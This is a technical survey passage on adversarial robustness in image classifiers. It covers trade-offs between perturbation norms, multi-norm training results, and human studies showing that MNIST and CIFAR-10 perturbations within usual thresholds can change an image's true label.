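The direction of a change matters in L∞ too. In one cited example, a perturbation of 16/255 makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, while random noise with the same limit looks meaningless to a viewer.

### Perturbation types that need opposite features

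Since each norm misses some perturbations, one might require robustness under several norms at once. Suppose the adversary may choose, for each image, either an L∞ change of up to 0.3 or an L1 change of up to 20, so that the perturbation set is the union of two balls. Neither feature is robust to this set, because the L∞ limit exceeds the background's critical epsilon of 0.2 and the L1 limit exceeds the strokes' critical epsilon of 12.5.

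Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that no feature survives in one simple task. They use the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a strong number $x_1$ usually equals the label and $d$ weak numbers each lean slightly towards it. With the earlier values, $d = 10{,}000$, the lean is $\eta = 0.03$, and $x_1$ is correct 95% of the time. Reversing the lean of all the weak numbers means shifting each by 0.06, a change with an L∞ size of 0.06, an L2 size of 6 and an L1 size of 600. Reversing $x_1$ has size 2 in all three norms.

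Under L∞, as before, the sign of $x_1$ is the safer choice, because a change of 0.06 reverses the weak numbers. Under L1, a change of 2 can reverse the sign of $x_1$ but barely affects the sum of the weak numbers, which averages 300 for class $+1$, with a standard deviation of 100.

The proof that no classifier can do well against both goes as follows. Consider inputs whose strong number looks like class $+1$ and whose weak numbers look like class $-1$. The L∞ adversary can produce them from class $+1$ by shifting the weak numbers. The L1 adversary can produce them from class $-1$ by reversing the strong one. The two groups of inputs have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier must treat them alike. If it answers $+1$ on 70% of them, it is right 70% of the time against the L∞ adversary and 30% of the time against the L1 adversary. The same argument applies with the classes exchanged,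 and so

$$\Pr[C(x+\delta_\infty) = y] + \Pr[C(x+\delta_1) = y] = 1,$$

where $\delta_\infty$ and $\delta_1$ are these two particular attacks. Stronger attacks can only lower the sum. Average robust accuracy over the two perturbation types is therefore at most 50%, which a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. Their bound holds even if $x_1$ is never wrong, whereas the earlier trade-off between clean and robust accuracy held only if $x_1$ was sometimes wrong. They extend the argument to any Lp norm with $p$ below 2, paired with its dual.

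The result depends on the thresholds, which are $2\eta$ for L∞ and 2 for L1. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh change the model slightly, so that $x_1$ is right about 97.7% of the time and $\eta = 2/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.02 for 10,000 weak numbers. They then allow an L∞ change of $1.5\eta$ or an L1 change of 3. A non-linear classifier has an error of at most 35% against the union of the two. It adds a fixed multiple of the *sign* of $x_1$ to a weighted sum of the weak numbers, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing $x_1$ further past zero.

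But that classifier fails against an adversary who may mix the two kinds of change. Two thirds of the L∞ allowance can shift the average of every weak number to zero, and one third of the L1 allowance can set $x_1$ to zero. The input then carries no information about the label, so no classifier can beat 50%. A linear classifier, however, is as robust to mixtures as to the union, because a mixture changes its weighted sum by an average of the two separate effects, which cannot exceed the larger one.

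### Rotations and translations

Robustness to small rotations conflicts with L∞ robustness for a different reason. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the model's numbers in a grid and let the strong number vary a little around the label. They represent a rotation or translation as a rearrangement that can move the strong number to any of $N$ positions. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives $N = 49$. The weak numbers all have the same distribution, so rearranging them among themselves has no effect, and the adversary's only useful option is to hide the strong number.

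A classifier can resist the swap by ignoring those $N$ positions and adding up the rest, but then it relies on weak numbers that a small L∞ change can reverse. If it relies on the strong number, the adversary can replace that number with a weak one that points to the wrong class. With 49 positions to choose from, the adversary can usually find a weak number that points clearly to the wrong class. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average error over the two perturbation types is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, which approaches the error of random guessing as $N$ grows. For $N = 49$ and at least 200 weak numbers, they estimate that separate classifiers can keep the error below 10% on each type, while any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

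This rotation is stylised, since a real one moves neighbouring pixels together. Tramèr and Boneh also warn that their distributions are much simpler than real data. The proofs show that such a conflict can exist, but measuring its size for real images requires experiments.

### The measured cost of training for several sets

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST with perturbation limits of 0.3 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, and on CIFAR-10 with limits of 4/255 in L∞ and about 7.8 in L1. Their spatial attacks rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. They trained a separate network for each perturbation type, then trained single networks on several types at once, using either the most damaging example for each image (the "max" strategy) or the examples from every attack (the "avg" strategy).

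If there were no conflict, a single network could match each specialist on that specialist's attack, and its accuracy against the union could be as high as the weakest specialist's. The table compares that ceiling with the results of the "max" strategy.

| Data and attacks | Specialists' robust accuracy | Ceiling for the union | One network, union |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: L∞, L1, L2 | 91.1%, 78.5%, 71.8% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
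| MNIST: L∞, spatial | 91.4%, 94.6% | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10: L∞, L1 | 71.0%, 66.2% | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10: L∞, spatial | 71.0%, 82.5% | 71.0% | 65.7% |

In three of the four cases, accuracy drops by between 5 and 8 percentage points, far less than the theorem's simple task suggests. Real images evidently contain some features that survive both types of change. But networks trained on only one type did badly against the other. The MNIST network trained on L∞ scored 12.1% against L1 attacks, and the one trained on L1 scored 0% against L∞ attacks.

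The loss of 19 points on MNIST comes partly from the training method. The L∞ specialist's first layer contained filters that respond only when a pixel passes roughly 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an L∞ change of 0.3 rarely crosses either value. An L1 or L2 attack can change a few pixels enough to cross them, but gradient-based attacks fail to find those pixels because the gradient at a blank pixel is zero. The networks trained on all three norms learned the same kind of filter. They appeared to resist L1 and L2 attacks during training, then failed against attacks that use no gradients. The 52.4% is therefore a poor estimate of what is achievable on MNIST.

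On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on several types of perturbation classified all their attacked training images correctly, so this training reduced accuracy only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised examples because they could not find features robust to both attacks. Mixed attacks lowered accuracy further. Combining a small rotation with a small L∞ change reduced the MNIST network's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%, and the CIFAR-10 network's from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, as one would expect from networks that behave almost linearly near each image.

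The time needed to train on every attack also grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Later methods often pick one attack at random for each step, which takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, note that networks trained this way are less robust to the union than those trained on the worst attack. They find that L∞ and L1 conflict most at the usual CIFAR-10 limits, and that a single pass of L1 training removes much of an L∞-trained network's L∞ robustness. Their method penalises differences between a network's outputs under the two attacks. It reached up to 53.3% accuracy against the union of L1, L2 and L∞ on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) applies similar joint and worst-case strategies to networks whose robustness a verifier can prove.

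Results from 2025 and 2026 are somewhat better, but the conflict remains. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mixture of specialist networks, reports 18.23% accuracy against the union of three norms on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Its best competitor scored 15.86%. *Generalist++* (2025) reports 33.38% on the same dataset, but only against L∞ and L2. Leaving out L1 makes the task easier, so the two figures are not comparable. Across ten leaderboard models, *Auto-ART* found that worst-case accuracy over several norms averaged 23.5 points below the L∞ figure, and that L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

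However, which norm is hardest depends on the thresholds. *S2O* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 networks with two sets of thresholds, keeping the L1 threshold at 12 in both.

| Limits (L∞, L2, L1) | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

Accuracy is lowest under L1 with the smaller L∞ and L2 limits, and under L2 with the larger ones. L1 accuracy falls by 7.3 points with the larger limits, although the L1 limit is the same, which suggests that training a network to resist larger L∞ and L2 changes reduces its L1 robustness somewhat. In both rows, accuracy under the union is almost equal to the lowest accuracy under a single norm, so nearly every image classified correctly under the hardest attack is also classified correctly under the others. Tramèr and Boneh had noticed the same pattern and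 suggested that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

The conflict need not be symmetric. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and measured how training against each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. Training on Lp attacks helped against most semantic attacks, which change an image in more meaningful ways than adding bounded noise. But training on most semantic attacks reduced Lp robustness, and overall, the losses outweighed the gains.

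### How concentrated L1 attacks need to be

An L1 limit caps the total change but lets the adversary concentrate it in a few pixels or spread it over many. Adding a limit on each pixel's change removes some of that freedom, because the permitted changes must then lie inside both an L1 ball and an L∞ ball.

With an L1 limit of 20 and an L∞ limit of 0.3, the stroke and background features are both non-robust to the union, where a change only has to meet one of the limits, but both are robust if a change must meet both. The L∞ limit then stops the adversary from lowering the stroke average by more than 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 it would need. The L1 limit, spread over 630 pixels, lets the adversary lower the background average by only about 0.03.

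In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested caps of this kind on real networks. They kept the L1 limit fixed, at 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet, and lowered the largest permitted change to any colour value. For ordinarily trained networks, concentration mattered little. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. On an ImageNet network, one attack succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Using the full L1 limit under that cap requires changing at least 1,275 colour values.

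The attack has to account for the cap while it searches. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped finished perturbations to a cap of 16/255, one attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with about 92% when it searched within the cap.

Adversarially trained networks gave more varied results. For networks trained on L∞ changes, the attack APGD kept 95% of its success only when the L1 ball was uncapped, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This fits the theory, since L∞ training makes a network resist small changes spread over many pixels, which leaves large changes to a few pixels as the obvious way to attack it. But a second L1 attack, SLIDE, kept all its success against the same ImageNet network under a cap of 4/255. SLIDE succeeded on only 6% of the images, compared with 21% for APGD, so it may have found only the images that were easy to attack.

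## Digits that change identity inside the permitted set

Robust accuracy counts a prediction on an altered image as correct only if it matches the original image's label. Tramèr and colleagues asked people to label altered MNIST digits and found that, at the larger perturbation thresholds, people often saw a different digit from the original.

### The distance to another true label

For an image $x$ with true label $y$, Tramèr and colleagues define

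$$\varepsilon^\star(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : h^\star(x+\delta) \text{ is a class other than } y\}.$$

$\varepsilon^\star(x)$ is the size of the smallest change to the image $x$ after which people would read a different digit. Changes that make the digit unreadable do not count, since the result has no correct label. The value depends on the norm. If the moved strokes in the opening example are enough to turn the 4 into a 9, then $\varepsilon^\star(x)$ for that image is at most 20 in L0 and at most 4.5 in L2. Unlike a critical epsilon, $\varepsilon^\star(x)$ is defined for each image separately and does not involve a feature or a classifier.

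If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\varepsilon^\star(x)$, the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ contains an image that people would label differently from $x$. A classifier that labels $x$ correctly and gives the same answer throughout the ball mislabels that image. This is an invariance error. A better network or more training data cannot prevent it, because any classifier that meets both requirements makes this error.

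A smaller $\varepsilon$ avoids the forced error but can allow the opposite one, a sensitivity error. Under L2, the grey background from the previous section is a larger change than rewriting 25 pixels to make a new digit. An $\varepsilon$ small enough to exclude the rewriting therefore also excludes the grey background, and a network robust only within that $\varepsilon$ may still change its answer on the greyed digit. No single threshold rules out both errors as long as some harmless change is larger under the norm than a change of digit.

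How many errors this forces depends on how many images have a small $\varepsilon^\star(x)$. Suppose a classifier is correct throughout the ball for a share $r$ of the test images, and $\varepsilon^\star(x) \le \varepsilon$ for a share $q$. Then at least a share $r + q - 1$ of the images are in both groups, and each of these has a guaranteed invariance error. The paper does not give this bound, but it follows directly. With $r = 90\%$ and $q = 30\%$, at least 20% of the images have such an error. Once $r + q$ exceeds 1, each further percentage point of robust accuracy raises the guaranteed minimum share of images with an invariance error by one point.

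*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a workshop precursor by the same five researchers, gives two simple cases. In the first, no attack can change the output of a classifier that always answers "3", but the classifier makes an invariance error whenever someone turns a 3 into another digit. In the second, a network that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 is very robust under L∞, because most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1. But suppose someone changes each pixel by at most 0.49, lowering the ink of a handwritten 1 from pixel value 1 to 0.51 and drawing the extra strokes of a 4 at 0.49. People see an evenly grey 4, while rounding deletes the new strokes and restores the original 1.

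### Turning one digit into another

Nobody can compute $\varepsilon^\star(x)$ exactly, because a person would have to judge every image in the ball. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for small edits that change the digit. Each successful edit puts an upper limit on $\varepsilon^\star(x)$ for that image. Their automated search does not use the networks under test, so they could test many networks on the same edited digits.

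For L0, the search starts from a test image, say an 8, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Take the training images of all other digits, leave out the 20% least typical, and add copies rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. These alterations should not affect which digit a person reads.
2. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the paper's example, it is a 3.
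3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8 (three clusters give eight combinations), and let a generative network, which estimates how plausible an image is as a member of a class, choose among the results.

The last two steps trim the changes because many differences between two handwritten digits have nothing to do with which digits they are. In the example, one cluster of changes turns the 8 into a 3, so adding pixels at the bottom is unnecessary. Trimming halved the number of changed pixels on average.

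The L∞ search is simpler. It picks a target digit that tends to give convincing results (for a 1, always a 7 or a 4), finds a similar image of that digit, and moves every pixel of the original towards it by at most $\varepsilon$. One of the researchers also edited 50 random test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit. People labelled the unmodified images very reliably, with unanimous agreement on 98 out of 100 and over 90% agreement on the other two.

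| Edit | Share of images that changed label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated, about 25 pixels | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The jump between 0.3 and 0.4 makes sense given the pixel values in MNIST images. At 0.3, a perturbation can lower existing strokes from 1 to 0.7 and raise blank pixels from 0 to 0.3, so the old digit still stands out. At 0.4, the values become 0.6 and 0.4, so the new strokes are nearly as dark as the old ones.

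These percentages are lower bounds on the share of digits with $\varepsilon^\star(x)$ inside the limit, since a failed edit does not show that no edit would work. At 0.4, the automated search clearly missed most of the possibilities. A researcher who wanted the label to change made the most successful examples by hand. These edits count as much as any others because robust accuracy is a claim about every permitted change. The researcher's aim would matter if the question were how often such digits turn up by accident. The judges did not know which digit the researcher was aiming for.

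At 0.3, the usual MNIST threshold, a person who tried to change the digit succeeded only about a quarter of the time, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points because the study used 50 images. So the usual threshold is too large for a substantial minority of digits, but this study does not show that it is too large for most. Jacobsen and colleagues add that some pairs of digits are easier to change into each other than other pairs, which makes it hard to find one threshold that suits the whole dataset.

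The counts are also inconsistent. For the L0 edits, the 2020 paper reports that judges agreed on a new label for 55 images, agreed on the original label for 34 and did not agree on 18, which adds up to 107. The 2019 version gives 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100, though its table also gives 55% for changed labels. For L∞ at 0.3, the 2019 text gives 14 changed labels, but the table gives 21%. The higher figures probably count every image whose most common answer was a new digit, and the lower ones apply the 70% rule. Under the stricter rule, nearly half of the L0 edits still succeed.

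The 18 images that people could not agree on are a problem for any definition that relies on a true label. They lie close to ordinary test images, and robust accuracy still requires a classifier to give them the original label.

### Robust networks agree with people less often

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the successfully edited digits and counted how often each network's label matched the one people gave. The table compares that rate with ordinary robust accuracy at the same perturbation limit. ABS (analysis by synthesis) classifies an image by how well a learned model of each digit can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS first rounds the pixels to black or white.

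| Network | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

Neither of the two networks with high robust accuracy at 0.3 detected any change of digit at that limit. Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger edit is more likely to change a network's answer as well. The adversarially trained network does badly on both measures at 0.4. An attack can change its answer on almost any digit with noise that leaves the digit readable, yet the network mostly misses edits of the same size that change which digit people see.

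The results for L0 edits were similar. The ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of the successful edits, compared with 38% for a network designed for L0 robustness and 27% for one trained on L2 changes.

However, the percentages at 0.3 come from about 21 images, so 33% is seven digits. There is also reason to doubt the ordinary network's lead. In the 2019 version, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the L0 edits, slightly less than ABS and the L∞-trained network, and on none of the L∞ edits. Comparisons between networks of different designs are therefore weak evidence about what robustness training does.

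In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues kept the network design the same and varied the L∞ training threshold from 0 to 0.4. The networks agreed with people less often as the threshold rose. Agreement on the L0 edits also fell as the limit in L1 training rose, up to 15. Even networks trained at an L∞ threshold below 0.1 made more invariance errors than an undefended network.

The argument from $\varepsilon^\star(x)$ does not predict that last result. It implies errors only inside the ball where a network is robust, and the output of a network trained at 0.2 can change at 0.3. Under sensitivity attacks at 0.3, such a network has a robust accuracy of only 6%. Yet it was also worse than an undefended network at detecting changes of digit at 0.3 and above. So some of the unwanted invariance extends past the training threshold, even though the robustness to noise stops near it.

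In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) repeated part of the original study with their own networks and 100 of the hand-made digits. Adversarial training at 0.3 lowered the networks' agreement with the human labels from 80.0% to 57.9%. This supports the claim about training, but it is not an independent check on the human labels, because the digits and labels come from that study.

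### A correct proof about the original labels

An attack can miss harmful changes, which is one reason to seek a proof of robustness instead. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which trains networks so that a verifier can prove their robustness.

The simplest such verifier works with ranges instead of single values. Suppose two pixels have values 1 and 0 and the L∞ limit is 0.4. The first can lie between 0.6 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.4. If a network computes twice the first minus the second, the result must lie between 0.8 and 2. The verifier computes these ranges layer by layer until it has one for each class score. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

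The verifier proves that this network keeps the correct original label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under every L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated edits at 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 hand-made edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

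These two scores are what one would expect from a network that ignores the edits. People changed their label on 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a classifier that always repeated the original label would score about 63% and 12%.

The proof contains no mistake. It establishes that

$$C(x+\delta) = y \quad\text{for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.4$$

on 87% of the test images. Calling this "87% accuracy under attack" needs a further premise, that $y$ is still the right answer for $x+\delta$. The verifier does not check that premise, and at 0.4 it is false for most digits. The proof then guarantees mistakes. If the 50 hand-edited images are typical, the earlier bound gives 87% + 88% − 100%, so at least 75% of test images have an altered version within the limit that the network is certain to get wrong.

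In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about certified networks in use. A certificate guarantees that the network's answer won't change within a given distance of the input, but not that the answer is right. They mainly worry that the input may already have been altered by an attack, in which case the certificate protects a wrong answer. In the MNIST case, the network's answer is correct for the original image, but the ball also includes images for which that answer is wrong.

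Excluding changes that alter the true label, as *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* does, could repair the definition. The network would no longer have to call an edited 3 a 3 when people see an 8. But if it still did, a test that starts from the original 3 would not count the error. The repaired definition treats a misclassified input as having an adversarial perturbation of size zero, so the error would appear only if someone added the edited digit to the test set as an 8.

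MNIST at an L∞ threshold of 0.3 is still a benchmark for certified training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that three well-tuned methods reach almost the same results on it, suggests that they have probably hit a performance barrier, and advises caution about reported advances on this benchmark. The human study gives another reason for caution, because a model could raise its certified score against the original labels partly by ignoring changes that people notice.

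### Features that are too robust

A network can give an image the same label after an edit changes the digit, and still do well on ordinary test images. This is odd because an edited 3 that people read as a 5 is a 5 that the network gets wrong, and one might expect such errors to lower its accuracy on real 5s.

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate how a classifier's errors can stay hidden, using points on two spheres of different sizes in 500 dimensions. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on without access to 10 of the coordinates, and it is nearly perfect on random test points. But an adversary can cause an invariance error by changing only those 10 coordinates, which moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one and leaves the classifier's output the same. The adversary can also cause a sensitivity error by starting on the outer sphere, shrinking the coordinates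 the classifier uses and enlarging the other 10, which changes the output although the point stays on the outer sphere. Both errors arise because the classifier lacks the same 10 coordinates.

MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large set of such images might not contain their edited digits. If so, a network can fit the data and still be far too invariant on inputs that lie between the images.

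That explains how a network can fit the training set. To do well on new images too, it needs a feature that predicts the label and survives very large changes. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature, and their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. Among handwritten digits in general, this count should be a poor predictor of whether the digit is an 8, because it depends on the pen and the size of the writing. In MNIST it predicts an 8 fairly well. It is also robust to changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, because a blank pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a fully inked one can fall only to 0.6, so neither crosses 0.5. Someone can add the missing strokes of an 8 to a 3 at a brightness of 0.4 without changing the count.

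Their toy task makes this exact. A hidden value $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the first two numbers of the input are

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \tfrac12(1+1/k)\\ -z & \text{with probability } \tfrac12(1-1/k).\end{cases}$$

There are also $d$ weak numbers, each normally distributed around $z/\sqrt{d}$ with variance $k$. The true label is the sign of $x_1$. In the real world $k is large, and at $k = 100$ the sign of $x_2$ matches the true label only 50.5% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues assume that preparing a dataset removes unusual inputs and so reduces $k$ to slightly above 1. At $k = 1.1$ the sign of $x_2$ matches the label 95.5% of the time, so $x_2$ becomes an artefact that predicts the label well only in this dataset.

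An L∞ change of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of $x_1$, and therefore the true label, while reversing the sign of $x_2$ takes a change of more than 1. The table shows worst-case accuracy at $k = 1.1$, ignoring the task's small share of wrong labels.

| Classifier and scoring | ε = 0 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_1$, original label | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
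| Sign of $x_2$, original label | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Sign of $x_1$, true label after the change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sign of $x_2$, true label after the change | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.4, both ways of scoring favour $x_1$. At 0.6, scoring against the original label gives 0% to the correct rule, the sign of $x_1$, and 95.5% to the artefact, the sign of $x_2$. Adversarial training at 0.6 uses the original labels, so it would train a network to rely on $x_2$ and ignore $x_1$, which defines the class. The definition of a robust feature given by Ilyas and colleagues likewise counts the sign of $x_2$ as robust at 0.6 and the sign of $x_1$ as non-robust, although the adversary makes $x_1$ fail only by changing the input's true class.

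The paper also claims that the most accurate ordinary classifier on this data is fragile because it uses the weak numbers, but that does not seem to follow from the task as written. The sign of $x_1$ is as accurate as any classifier can be, and it does not change under any perturbation smaller than 0.5. The claim would hold only if $x_1$ were hard to learn, an alternative the paper mentions in a footnote. The result about $x_2$ does not depend on this claim.

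The certified network shows that MNIST contains at least one overly robust feature, since a feature can be any function of the image and the network's output is such a function. It does not show which patterns the output depends on, so the bright-pixel count is only an illustration, and whether MNIST networks use something like $x_2$ remains open.

Digits are also a very simple case. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand such large changes. Claims about photographs, where the thresholds are much smaller, need separate evidence.

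Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, found a similar effect without needing human judges. They generated networks in which nodes of the same class link with one probability and nodes of different classes with another. Because they knew these probabilities, they could calculate a node's most likely class after an adversary had added or removed links. For most nodes, the usual perturbation sets contained many graphs in which that class had changed. Many nodes have only a few links, so an adversary can replace a node's whole neighbourhood even under a small L0 limit. Every classifier they tested kept its original prediction after the most likely class had changed.

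They also prove that when predictions are scored against the class after the change, the most accurate classifier for a newly added node can also be optimally robust, so accuracy and robustness need not conflict, at least in this setting. There is a loose parallel in language models. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) reversed the meaning of programming tasks by swapping a word, such as "max" for "min", and only 54% of the generated programs stopped passing the original tests.

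### Data augmentation and mixed training

If a network relies on $x_2$ because the dataset makes it predictive, one remedy is to randomise $x_2$ and the weak numbers during training, which would leave $x_1$ as the only useful number. For images, the usual way to do this is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images that keep their label.

Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against an adversary that first rotates and shifts a digit slightly and then adds an L∞ change. For each image, they tried ten random rotations and shifts, searched for the worst L∞ change to each, and trained on the most harmful result. Training with an L∞ limit of 0.25 or more worked only if they started at 0.2 and raised the limit in steps.

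Robust accuracy against this combined adversary fell as the threshold grew. This drop is partly desirable, because at large thresholds a network can score high only by repeating labels that people no longer accept. The augmented networks agreed with people more often on the edited digits, but at large thresholds they still did worse than an undefended network.

The choice of augmentation may be part of the reason. Rotating or shifting a digit barely changes its number of bright pixels, so this training would not remove that artefact. Varying the stroke thickness would target it directly, but augmentation generally removes only the artefacts that someone has thought of.

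Rauter and colleagues tried a more direct approach, training on edited digits labeled by people. They made 500 of these digits with the automated method, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer for each digit as its label.

| Training | Unmodified digits | L∞ attack at 0.3 | Agreement with people on hand-made edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
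| Adversarial, then edited digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once recovered more than half of the lost agreement and lowered robust accuracy by about ten points. Training on the edited digits afterwards undid much of the robustness. The simultaneous run was unstable, and stopping it after 923 iterations would have given 87% and 76%. But Rauter and colleagues picked that point from the test results, so a new run might not do as well. Each robustness score comes from only 100 images.

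## Whether the usual thresholds preserve the label of a photograph

At the usual MNIST threshold, an adversary can turn some digits into different ones. The usual limit for photographs is much lower, 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and researchers generally call changes of that size small. "Small" can mean that people don't notice the change, that the image keeps its true label, or that a model's prediction stays the same, and any of these can be true without the others.

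Suppose an attack adds faint coloured speckle to a photograph of a horse. A viewer may notice the speckle and still see a horse, and a network that now classifies the picture as a dog has made a sensitivity error. Another change of the same size might make the picture look like a dog. If the network then classifies it as a dog, its label matches what the viewer sees, but robust accuracy still counts this as a failure.

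### Whether people notice the change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how visible these changes are. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 images of birds, 224 by 224 pixels in size. These were ten photographs, each shown in its original version and in four attacked versions with L∞ limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants judged whether each image had been altered.

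Participants almost always missed the changes at 1/255. They detected most of the changes at 4/255 and above, and over 80% at 8/255. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary viewing, since the instructions included examples of altered images. Four fifths of the images were altered, and anyone who always answered "altered" would have had a perfect detection rate, but the misses at 1/255 show that participants weren't doing this.

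Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8/255 may be "too easily noticed to be considered truly successful adversarial attacks", and that attacks with a small epsilon are the greater danger. That makes sense where a human operator is watching for tampering. But whether people notice a change has little bearing on which features a classifier should use, because visible noise doesn't change which bird a photograph shows. They did not ask anyone what the altered images showed.

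### The CIFAR-10 images that fooled a strong network

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether the usual thresholds preserve a photograph's label. They had trained a network that correctly classified 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and 73.71% under L∞ changes of up to 8/255, the best result at the time. They measured the second figure with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and the network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

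Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each of these 2,629 images, choosing among the ten classes and rating their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, did the same. The three people then labelled the originals.

On the attacked images, the people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 44% of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would also correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. This gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set.

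An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence, since people sometimes guess correctly. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and a majority of the raters gave the same wrong answer, often because the attack had added features of a bird, a deer or a dog. The remaining invalid images no longer showed any class clearly.

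| Attacked test images | Number | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network wrong, original class still visible | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, no class clearly visible | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network wrong, a different class visible | about 284 | 2.8% |

Only the images in the last row have clearly changed their true label. The 443 unclear images are like the MNIST edits that people could not agree on, and may have no correct label. The weaker attack used in training can also put the label in doubt. In one example it turned a horse into something that may pass for a dog, which adversarial training would teach the network to call a horse.

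Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. Their network's score then rises to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

But removing the whole image can overstate the network's accuracy. AutoAttack returned one harmful change for each image, and the ball contains many others. For a horse that the attack turned into a dog, another permitted change may fool the network and leave the horse recognisable. The network's accuracy under label-preserving changes is still 73.71% on the full test set if such a change exists for all 727 images, and 80.98% if it exists for none of them. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the attack with the invalid changes excluded and have people judge each new candidate.

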